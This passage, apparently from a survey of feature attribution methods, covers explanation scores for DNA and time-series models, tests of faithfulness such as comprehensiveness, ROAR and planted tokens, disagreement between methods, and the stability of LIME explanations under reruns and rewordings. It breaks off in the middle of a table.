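Suppose the slopes at one position are 5 for A, 4 for C, 4 for G and 3 for T, and the sequence has a G there. Gradient × input gives the G a score of 4, so it looks important. But judging by the slopes, replacing it with A would raise the output by only 1, replacing it with T would lower it by 1, and replacing it with C would change nothing. The score mostly reflects what would happen if the four numbers encoding the base added up to more than 1, which is impossible in DNA.

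The correction is to subtract the average of the four slopes from each one:

corrected slope = slope − (slope for A + slope for C + slope for G + slope for T) / 4

The correction leaves 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the G scores zero. For gradient × input, it gives the same score as using a baseline with a quarter of each letter. It also works for proteins, where the average is over 20 amino acids. Text embeddings have no equally simple correction, because a language model usually has far more tokens than embedding dimensions, and the differences between tokens can point in any direction.

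Large errors of this kind were common in networks trained on artificial DNA. The slopes pointed more than 30° away from the set of valid inputs at 20% to 40% of positions, and more than 60° away at 5% to 15% of positions. Majdandzic and colleagues trained each network 50 times from different random starting values, and the correction consistently brought the scores closer to the motifs they had planted in the sequences. Larger starting values increased the errors, which suggests that some of the noise is left over from before training.

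Nobody knows the correct scores for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues compared each network's scores with the average from 50 similar networks. This is a reasonable way to detect random noise, but it can't detect an error that all 50 networks share. They also warn that the correction removes only one source of noise. ISM doesn't need the correction because it never gives the network an invalid sequence.

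### From letter scores to motifs

A list of 1,000 letter scores doesn't show which patterns recur across a genome. TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, finds these patterns by grouping high-scoring stretches from many sequences:

1. It adds up the letter scores in a window that slides along each sequence.
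2. It compares these totals with totals from shuffled sequences, or with a statistical estimate of the noise, and sets a threshold. By default, between 3% and 20% of windows pass.
3. It takes the highest-scoring window, extends it on both sides, and saves the result as a *seqlet*. It discards windows that overlap the seqlet by more than half and repeats the step.
4. It measures how similar the seqlets are to each other, also checking the reverse direction, since DNA has two strands.
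5. It groups similar seqlets into motifs.

TF-MoDISco works better when it also uses estimates of how other letters at each position would have scored. Two copies of a motif may differ by a letter, but these estimates can show that the network responded to the same pattern in both places.

Step 4 needs a measure of similarity. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other lists. The first has the same 4 but zeros elsewhere, and its correlation with the original is 0.98. The second has a zero in place of the 4 but is otherwise identical, and its correlation is only 0.87. Because correlation lets one large score outweigh six smaller ones, they replace it with a continuous version of the Jaccard index.

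Researchers can then look up the motifs in a database. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) ran TF-MoDISco on up to 10,000 seqlets and matched the results to known human motifs. A match is good evidence that the network has learned something biological, but a motif with no match could be a discovery or an artifact.

### Checking scores in the laboratory

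Attributions are much easier to check for DNA than for text. A laboratory can change a letter of DNA and measure the effect, but nobody can measure how much the word "not" really contributes to a review.

*Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* describes such a check on a *promoter*, a stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active. The researchers ran ISM on 1,000 versions of the promoter, trying the three alternative bases at each of 156 positions, which gave 468,000 altered sequences. They used rank correlations to compare the predictions with laboratory measurements for 264 substitutions in one region and 78 in another.

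A comparison like this tests the model more than the explanation. An ISM score is the change that the model predicts, so if the laboratory measures a different effect, the model's prediction is wrong, though the score may still describe the model correctly. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, similarly warn that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalizes poorly. With gradient or DeepLIFT scores, a mismatch could come from the model or the method, so it helps to run ISM on the same sequence first.

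Researchers can also test whole motifs on the model. Removing a motif shows whether the prediction depends on it, and inserting it into random sequences shows whether the motif alone is enough to produce the prediction. Averaging over many random sequences reduces the influence of any one background. Laboratories can run similar tests, but Nagai and colleagues note that dense sets of changes are feasible only at a few places in the genome.

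### Genomic and protein language models

Some newer models learn from sequences alone, much as text models do. Nagai and colleagues explain why this has worked better for proteins than for DNA that regulates genes. Evolution tightly limits which amino acids can appear at each position of a protein, so protein sequences contain a lot of information about structure. In regulatory DNA, many different sequences can have the same effect, and the few letters that matter are mixed in with many that don't. Language models trained on whole genomes often learn less useful information about human regulatory DNA than models trained on laboratory measurements.

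Their tokenizers can also make single-letter scores harder to get. If a model reads DNA in blocks of six letters, a gradient method gives one score to "GATAAC" as a whole, and dividing that score by six would hide which letter mattered. ISM still works, but each substitution replaces the whole token. With a tokenizer that merges frequent strings, changing one letter can also move the boundaries between tokens, so the score includes the effect of splitting the neighboring letters differently. Models that read one letter or one amino acid at a time avoid this problem.

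*The Dark Regulome* (2026) provides some evidence on stability in genomic models by comparing three ways of disrupting 9,512 stretches of DNA: replacing their letters with N (an unknown letter), shuffling them in place, and substituting random letters. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores were between 0.75 and 0.89. The top-100 lists had about 30% of their entries in common, far above the 1% expected by chance, and 28 stretches appeared on all three. But a laboratory that could test only 100 candidates would get a mostly different list depending on the method of disruption.

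The paper also compares these results with Integrated Gradients on the Caduceus model. Of 526 peaks in the gradient scores, 82% overlapped stretches of sequence that had a noticeable effect when disrupted. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many peaks would overlap by chance.

### Dividing a time series into segments

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace. A single measurement is a poor unit for attribution because its neighbors usually have almost the same value, so removing it takes away little information. Setting it to zero can also create a spike, which a model may treat as a signal. The evidence for a prediction is more often in the shape of a longer stretch, such as one wave of a heartbeat.

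*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series by dividing them into segments. It cuts the series into short windows and matches each one to the most similar other window. If two adjacent windows have different best matches, it marks a possible boundary between them. It removes a segment by replacing it with a background signal estimated from the frequencies in the series, which is more realistic than zeros.

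Simpler ways of choosing segments may work just as well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including the one from LIMESegment, on five datasets with four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and segments of equal length did as well as or better than most of the others, partly because the other methods often produced segments of nearly equal length. The tests measured only how predictions changed, so they don't show which segments a doctor would find easier to read.

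Segments of different lengths cause a problem when a test needs a score for every time step. Suppose a ten-step segment scores 0.30 and a two-step segment scores 0.20. Giving every step its segment's full score makes the long segment look more important and raises the total from 0.5 to 3.4. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each segment's score by its length, which gives 0.03 and 0.10 per step and preserves the total. This improved the test results most when segment lengths varied a lot.

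Other methods derive the units from the data. *ShapeX* (2025) learns characteristic shapes during training and assigns Shapley values to the segments that match them. For series with several variables, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups variables that depend on each other, then divides each group at the times when its behavior changes. One unit might be heart rate and blood pressure during the same ten minutes.

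### TimeSHAP: events, features and cells

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts. The network's input is a grid with a column for each event, such as a login or a payment, and a row for each feature, such as the amount or location. TimeSHAP replaces whole columns with average values to score events, and whole rows to score features. Earlier methods changed only the latest event, so they gave past events no credit. With TimeSHAP, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the model's score on average.

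The model's input may contain hundreds of events, so TimeSHAP groups old ones together. It begins by treating everything before the latest event as one group. It then moves the boundary back one event at a time until the older group's Shapley value is below a threshold. Each step needs only the four combinations of including or excluding the two groups. The table shows the effect on 1,000 histories that the model had flagged as fraud.

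| Threshold | Median number of events to score | Histories short enough for exact Shapley values | Relative variation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 138.5 | 10% | 1.71 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 79% | 0.68 |

The last column is the standard deviation divided by the average score. Without grouping, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Some of the improvement from grouping may come from the measure itself, because dividing by an average close to zero gives a very large number, and grouping removes many of the events with averages that small. Even at 0.68, one run isn't a reliable guide to an event's exact score. As with PartitionSHAP, opposite effects within a group can cancel out.

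Scoring every cell separately would require far too many combinations, so TimeSHAP gives individual scores only to cells that belong to both an important event and an important feature, and groups the rest. In one illustration with 60 events and 10 features, two events and three features are important, which reduces the 600 cells to 13 units.

In one history of 286 events, TimeSHAP gave the payment under review a score of 0.001. The highest score, 0.48, went to a change in account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and several payments. Fraud analysts recognized this pattern as typical of stolen accounts. The customer's age also had high scores across many cases, and a later audit found more false alarms for older customers. The scores helped Bento and colleagues decide what to check, but they didn't prove that the model was unfair, since fraudsters may target older people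 more often.

### The right time but the wrong feature

An attribution method for multivariate time series has to find both the right time and the right feature. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested how well methods do this on 70 artificial datasets, most of them with 50 features over 50 time steps. They placed the signal at known times and features, and kept only models that were over 95% accurate.

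Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature at those times, even those containing only noise. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did, and with one common recurrent network the scores were hardly better than random. The methods did much better when a convolutional network processed the grid as an image or when the series had only one feature. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods do not properly separate the time and feature dimensions, but they do not identify the exact mathematical cause.

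Their solution, *temporal saliency rescaling*, handles time and features separately. It masks each time step and measures how much all the attribution scores change. For the time steps that matter, it then does the same with each feature. A cell's final score is its time score multiplied by its feature score. The table shows a combined measure of precision and recall (higher is better) for a convolutional network, with the signal either in a fixed place or in one that varied between examples.

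| Method | Fixed place | Varying place |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepLIFT with Shapley values | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | **0.399** | **0.335** |

Rescaling helped in both cases, but it has to recompute the attribution scores for every masked time step and feature.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

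Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, show that the results of removal tests can depend on the class a model predicts. Missingness bias could cause this. For example, if a flat line is typical of a healthy machine, replacing readings with zeros may easily reverse a prediction of "faulty" but never a prediction of "healthy", however good the attribution scores are.

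Papadeas and colleagues also found that two tests could rank the same explanations differently. For one classifier of hand movements, Shapley values scored better on one test when missing segments were replaced with zeros, and better on the other when they were replaced with the training average. In the first test, the model's accuracy recovered as more of the series was replaced, although the test assumes that accuracy keeps falling.

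Artificial data avoid some of these problems because the location of the signal is known. *xaitimesynth* (2026) presents a software package for building tests with such data. *GRAIL* (2026) combines six datasets, two each of artificial data, heart traces and industrial sensor data. It scores each method, including TimeSHAP, using two ways of removing parts of the input. One is neutral but unrealistic, and the other is designed to produce realistic series.

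For the heart traces, GRAIL also uses cardiologists' markings of the waves in each heartbeat. An explanation that agrees with these markings is plausible but may not be faithful, since the classifier may rely on some other part of the trace.

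## Testing whether scores reflect the model

A method that always highlights the first word of a review is perfectly stable across reruns and retraining, but it reveals nothing about the model. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately from stability.

The two goals can conflict. If "dull" and "slow" nearly always appear in the same reviews, two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words, and faithful rankings of word importance must then differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this conflict.

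Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so every test needs a substitute. The most common one is the effect of removing the highest-ranked words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the target score after removing the top-ranked units. *Sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those units. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

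Suppose a classifier gives "a superb, moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.85 without "moving", 0.80 without "superb", and 0.50 without either. Removing "a" or "film" has no effect. An explanation that ranks "superb" and "moving" highest has a two-word comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. An explanation that ranks "film" first and "superb" second has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10.

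Testing only the top two words is arbitrary. A *deletion curve* plots the model's output as words are removed one at a time, highest-ranked first, and an *insertion curve* plots it as they are added to an empty text in the same order.

| Curve and ranking | 0 words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: superb, moving, film, a | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.65** |
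| Deletion: film, superb, moving, a | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Insertion: superb, moving, film, a | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.84** |
| Insertion: film, superb, moving, a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

A lower average is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion, so the first ranking does better on both. Papers don't always use the same definitions. Some count how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the drop, and some define sufficiency so that higher is better.

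### A test that resembles the method

These tests remove words, and so do many attribution methods. When a comprehensiveness test removes only one word, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks words by how much the model's output drops when each is removed, and the test measures that same drop. This is true even if the shortened text is unnatural, as long as the method and the test remove words in the same way.

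*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search builds a ranking word by word and keeps the most promising partial rankings. Even when it kept only one partial ranking, it clearly beat LIME, the best standard method in the comparison, and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these two measures as the standard of quality has no reason not to use the search.

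A test that removes words the same way as the attribution method is fine for a user who only wants to know which words change the prediction when a mask replaces them. But if strange inputs distort the method's scores, the distortion will improve its results on the test.

Checking how closely the scores satisfy completeness has a similar flaw. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically.

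### Retraining after each removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from image recognition. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and score the words in every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly masked words.

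One test masks the words with the highest scores and trains a new model on the masked text, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. If those words matter, performance should fall faster as more of them are masked than it does when words are masked at random.

Redundant words can still make a good explanation do badly on this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it," masking "great" leaves "liked", and the new model can learn to use that instead. *Recursive ROAR* therefore recalculates the scores with each new model before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it. On one set of medical records, plain gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version.

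The table shows some results for an LSTM and RoBERTa. In SNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3 contains artificial questions that require combining three facts. A score of 100 means the first round of masking removes all the useful information, 0 means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse than random.

| Dataset and network | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
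|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | **32.5** |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | **35.1** |
| SNLI, LSTM | **36.5** | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | **56.7** |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | **34.0** | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients is the best method in three rows and the worst in the other two, although it takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. Attention, which Jain and Wallace had criticized in similar LSTMs, is among the best methods on most datasets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the network and the task, so they don't recommend any one method for general use.

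Retraining also changes what the test measures. Each step produces a new model, so the result describes a type of network on a task rather than the particular model a user wants to understand. A list of the most informative words in the dataset would score well on this test even if the original model ignored some of them.

The masks can also reveal the correct label. The scores explain that label, so the method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, and its accuracy may rise. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. They left out SHAP because scoring a whole dataset with it after every round would take too long.

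Madsen and colleagues later avoided the retraining by using models already trained to handle texts with any share of words masked. They masked the highest-scoring words, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. At each step, they also checked whether the masked texts still resembled the model's training data.

Training doesn't match the test exactly, because training masks random words while the test masks the most important ones. Hase and colleagues note that an exact match would require training on masks chosen by the explanation methods.

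*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. It counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a specified set of edits within some tolerance and training has prepared the model for those edits. The second condition rules out most removal scores for ordinary language models.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also teach a model a rule and check whether the scores reveal it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented tokens that never occur in the real data, such as #0 and #1. They inserted these into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and relabeled the copies using one of three rules:

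- **Single token:** #0 or #1 determines the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the real texts plus these copies, enlarging each dataset by 20%. On new texts with planted tokens, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. The planted tokens must therefore drive the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them highest. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first (for single tokens) or in the top two on IMDb reviews.

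| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | **0.87** | **0.96** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | **0.81** |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | **0.71** | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT but found only about half the tokens in the LSTM's two-token rules. Success on the single-token rule also didn't carry over to the other rules.

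Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The Integrated Gradients row uses a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. With a baseline of zeros, its score for BERT's single token fell from 0.99 to 0.59. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm lowered the gradient method's score from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel.

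This test doesn't remove any words, so it gives removal methods no built-in advantage. But the accuracy check is less conclusive for the context rule. Every text in that test set contains the third token, so a model that ignored it would also get 100%. A method that ranked only #0 or #1 at the top would be right about such a model but score 0.5. Bastings and colleagues tried to discourage such models by adding lone planted tokens to some real texts without changing the labels, but the accuracy check doesn't show whether this worked.

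Madsen and colleagues object more broadly that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted rule. Success on such texts shows that a method can find simple rules about particular words, but the method may still incorrectly explain a review whose sentiment is spread over ten sentences.

### Comparing explanations of different sizes

Explanations that cover more text have an advantage in tests that remove that text. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, controlled for this when comparing scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. Their tasks have two-part inputs, such as a claim and its evidence, and each pair links one part to the other. The span explanation set the number of tokens to remove or keep for all three types.

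Sun and colleagues made 12 comparisons, using two datasets, two networks (BERT and BART) and three ways of computing scores. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. Spans had the best sufficiency in seven. They suggest that spans include neighboring words that contribute little to the prediction but make the kept text more meaningful. But on the fact-checking dataset, pairs and spans did not reliably beat random tokens on sufficiency.

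Spans also matched human annotations better than single tokens, which often did worse than random picks. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, and Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between plausibility and comprehensiveness.

In another test, they trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with or without the explanations. Spans helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons, raising the F1 score by up to 7.9 points. But the highlights may help the second model without being faithful to the first. For example, if a method tends to highlight "not" whenever the first model answers "contradiction", the second model can learn to predict the answer from the highlight.

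*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a related problem in tests on generative models. These tests use each token's score as the probability of keeping it, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while one real method kept eight. Random scores ranked second out of eight on sufficiency, behind the paper's own method, which kept 62 words.

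To fix this, the paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. All the methods then beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, random scores did at least as well as three of the eight methods, both for Llama and for a Mistral model of similar size. Methods beat random scores mostly at settings that kept more than half the words for sufficiency, or removed more than half for comprehensiveness. This is a poor result for the methods, but the test replaces embeddings with zeros, which could itself disrupt the models.

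The model's memory causes a further problem when the output is text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the top-ranked source sentences, has the model write a new answer, and uses a second model to judge whether this answer still implies the original statement. A model that has memorized the facts of someone's life can repeat them without the source. But it may have used the source the first time, so a small change in the answer doesn't prove that the scores were wrong.

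### What disagreement between methods shows

Users rarely have time for any of these tests, and many compare several methods instead. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had seen methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a follow-up study, participants were asked how they resolve disagreements. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they did not know.

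Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured how much attribution methods disagree on five text datasets. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether two methods put each pair of words in the same order. The average tau among LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

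Neely and colleagues argue against using agreement with established methods as evidence of faithfulness, which some researchers had done. One reason is that several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values give "good" in "not good" different scores only because they measure different things.

Kendall's tau also weights all pairs of words equally, including pairs that barely matter. Suppose two methods agree on the top two words of a 202-word review and order the other 200 at random. Their correlation would be about 0.02, although a user who looks only at the top two words would see no disagreement.

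Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. In the planted-token tests on BERT, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave identical results on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, but both found the single planted token in short film reviews only 29% of the time.

Disagreement is more informative when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their average correlation was only 0.28. Unimportant words may account for some of the disagreement, but the low correlation is a good reason to check both methods against exact Shapley values on short texts. Neely and colleagues conclude only that users can't treat the two as interchangeable.

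A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), recommends trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition. That would identify the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful.

### The same scores from models that behave differently

Even exact scores may not answer a user's question. The table compares the toy classifier with a second classifier that adds up a separate effect for each word.

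| Words present | Toy classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "not good" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Shapley value of "good" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Effect of deleting "good" from "not good" | **+0.30** | **−0.05** |

The two classifiers have identical Shapley values, but deleting "good" makes a positive prediction more likely with the first and less likely with the second, so the direction of the change can't be predicted from the scores.

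Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete and *linear*. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
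- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Most neural networks are flexible enough to represent these.

When a feature increases slightly, a model's output might rise or fall, and any given score can come from a model of either kind. If a user's rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to recognize the rising kind 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to recognize the falling kind at most 20% of the time, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin. The same is true of any other two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature.

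Completeness requires the scores to add up to the total change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. The output can rise or fall near the input without affecting that total, if changes elsewhere on the path from the baseline offset it.

For text, the theorem applies to Integrated Gradients, which works on the continuous values in embeddings. It doesn't directly cover features that record whether a word is present or absent, because they have only two values. The two classifiers above show that the same thing can still happen with such features.

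The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The experiments didn't include text.

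The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a model behaves. Scores are reliable if the model is linear, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user can also skip the scores and query the model directly. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. Many questions about words take far fewer runs. For example, a user can find out whether deleting "good" would make a positive prediction more likely by deleting it and running the model once more.

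## How stable the explanations are

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because of the method, the text or the model. LIME draws new random samples on each run, so its scores can change even when the text and model don't. Rewording the text may change how the model processes it, even if its answer stays the same, and retraining produces a different model. Faithful scores have to reflect these differences, so a disagreement between explanations counts against a method only if the model still works the same way.

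*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Even with a fixed model and input, SHAP scores can depend on a random seed and on a random sample of background data, so the paper treats each explanation as one draw from a range of possible ones. According to the paper, when scores come from retrained models, differences between them may reflect real differences between the models.

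### The same model and text, run again

By default, LIME runs the model on 5,000 altered versions of a text. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) varied this number from 1,000 to 7,000 for three BERT-type classifiers and compared the resulting explanations with the default one.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the default | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
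| Gender bias in short texts | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptoms and diagnoses | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDb reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The model and the text stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from LIME. Explanations were least stable for long texts because LIME has to estimate more scores from the same number of samples. Many words in a long review also have scores close to zero, so a little noise can reorder them. On IMDb, explanations became much more consistent above about 4,000 samples.

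Most users will run LIME twice with the same setting rather than change the number of samples. Burger and colleagues also measured this case. On IMDb with 4,500 samples, an average of about 83% of the top five words were still in the top five on a second run.

The random error in a regression shrinks only roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. (Mardaoui and Garreau's worst-case bound is too loose to show how many are enough.) KernelSHAP also samples at random and has the same problem, as the reruns in *More Than Words* showed.

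Plain gradients involve no sampling, and PartitionSHAP can avoid it by using a fixed tree, so repeated runs give the same scores. This repeatability isn't evidence of accuracy, though. Fixing LIME's random seed would also make every run identical, without reducing the error in its scores.

With a chatbot, the model itself may answer differently each time, and storing its answers, as Naudot and colleagues suggest, only hides this variation.

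Pramanik and colleagues tested how much the settings for picking the next token affect HETA and other attribution methods. They tried 54 combinations of four settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice is, with three random seeds. HETA's scores on three faithfulness measures changed by less than 1%, while those of other methods varied much more. However, two explanations can highlight different words and still get the same faithfulness score, so this test doesn't show that the explanations stayed the same.

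HETA's result is also less surprising than it looks, because the settings take effect only after the network has calculated its raw scores for the next token. They change nothing inside the network when the answer is held fixed, and if they lead to a different answer, the explanation has a different target. The same reasoning applies to Integrated Gradients, so it's unclear why the gradient methods in the comparison varied so much.

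### A reworded text with the same prediction

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for small rewordings that change an explanation but not the predicted label. They tested LIME and Integrated Gradients on film reviews and news. Burger and colleagues later did the same for LIME under stricter conditions.

| Condition | Sinha and colleagues | Burger and colleagues |
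|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New words | Similar meaning, same part of speech | Similar meaning, same part of speech |
| Words that could change | Up to half the text | About 10%, but at least three allowed |
| Highest-scored words | Could change | Had to stay |
| LIME samples | 500 | 1,500 to 4,500 |

Sinha and colleagues found that when fewer than 10% of the words in a text were changed, the rank correlation between the attribution scores before and after the change fell by over 20%. In one example, DistilBERT labels "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.98. Replacing three words gives "a occasionally exasperating flick", which the model still labels negative, but the explanation is very different.

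The label stays the same after the edits, but the model's confidence has dropped to 0.57, barely above the point where the label would change. The edits also replaced "tedious", the word that expressed the sentiment. The model evidently responds differently to the new words, so a faithful explanation should change too. An unchanged label is therefore only weak evidence that the model still relies on the same features.

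Another problem is that the LIME results are based on 500 samples instead of 5,000, which makes the random error about three times as large. Burger and colleagues argue that this greatly overstates LIME's instability. Integrated Gradients doesn't use sampling, so sampling can't explain the changes in its explanations.

Burger and colleagues avoided some of these problems by protecting the top words and comparing the results with plain reruns. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the model predicts peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" left the prediction the same but moved "joint" from third to 11th place.

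The table shows the share of top words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers. "Random rewording" replaces random words with near neighbors, and "targeted rewording" searches for the replacements that change the explanation most.

| Dataset and number of top words | Rerun, same text | Random rewording | Targeted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, top 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
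| Symptoms, top 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender bias, top 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On the two datasets with longer texts, random rewording changed the top words hardly more than rerunning LIME did. The effect was larger on the shortest texts, but changing three words in an 11-word text changes more than a quarter of it.

Targeted rewording removed another 8 to 10 points on the longer texts. Part of this drop may still be sampling noise, because the search runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps the one whose explanation differs most. It therefore tends to pick cases where the random samples happened to be unusual. A fairer comparison would rerun LIME on the unchanged text an equal number of times and use the explanation that differs most.

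The reworded texts were also less natural. On IMDb, their perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) was about twice that of the originals.

Some changes come from how LIME defines its units. In a tweet that a model labeled as hate speech, the search replaced "think" with "thinking", a word already in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single score, so after the edit the score for "thinking" covered two occurrences instead of one.

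These searches are most relevant to people worried about manipulation, such as a moderator who relies on highlighted words to review hate speech. They are much less useful for estimating how often an ordinary rewording would mislead a user.

### The verdict depends on the similarity measure

Researchers also have to decide how different two lists must be for an explanation to count as unstable. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this decision can determine the result.

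In one of their examples, a patient mentions heartburn, choking and vomiting, and the search replaces "vomit" with "puked". These are the four highest-scored words before and after:

| Rank | Original | Reworded | Share of top words in common so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn | 1/1 |
| 2 | eat | choking | 1/2 |
| 3 | vomit | puked | 1/3 |
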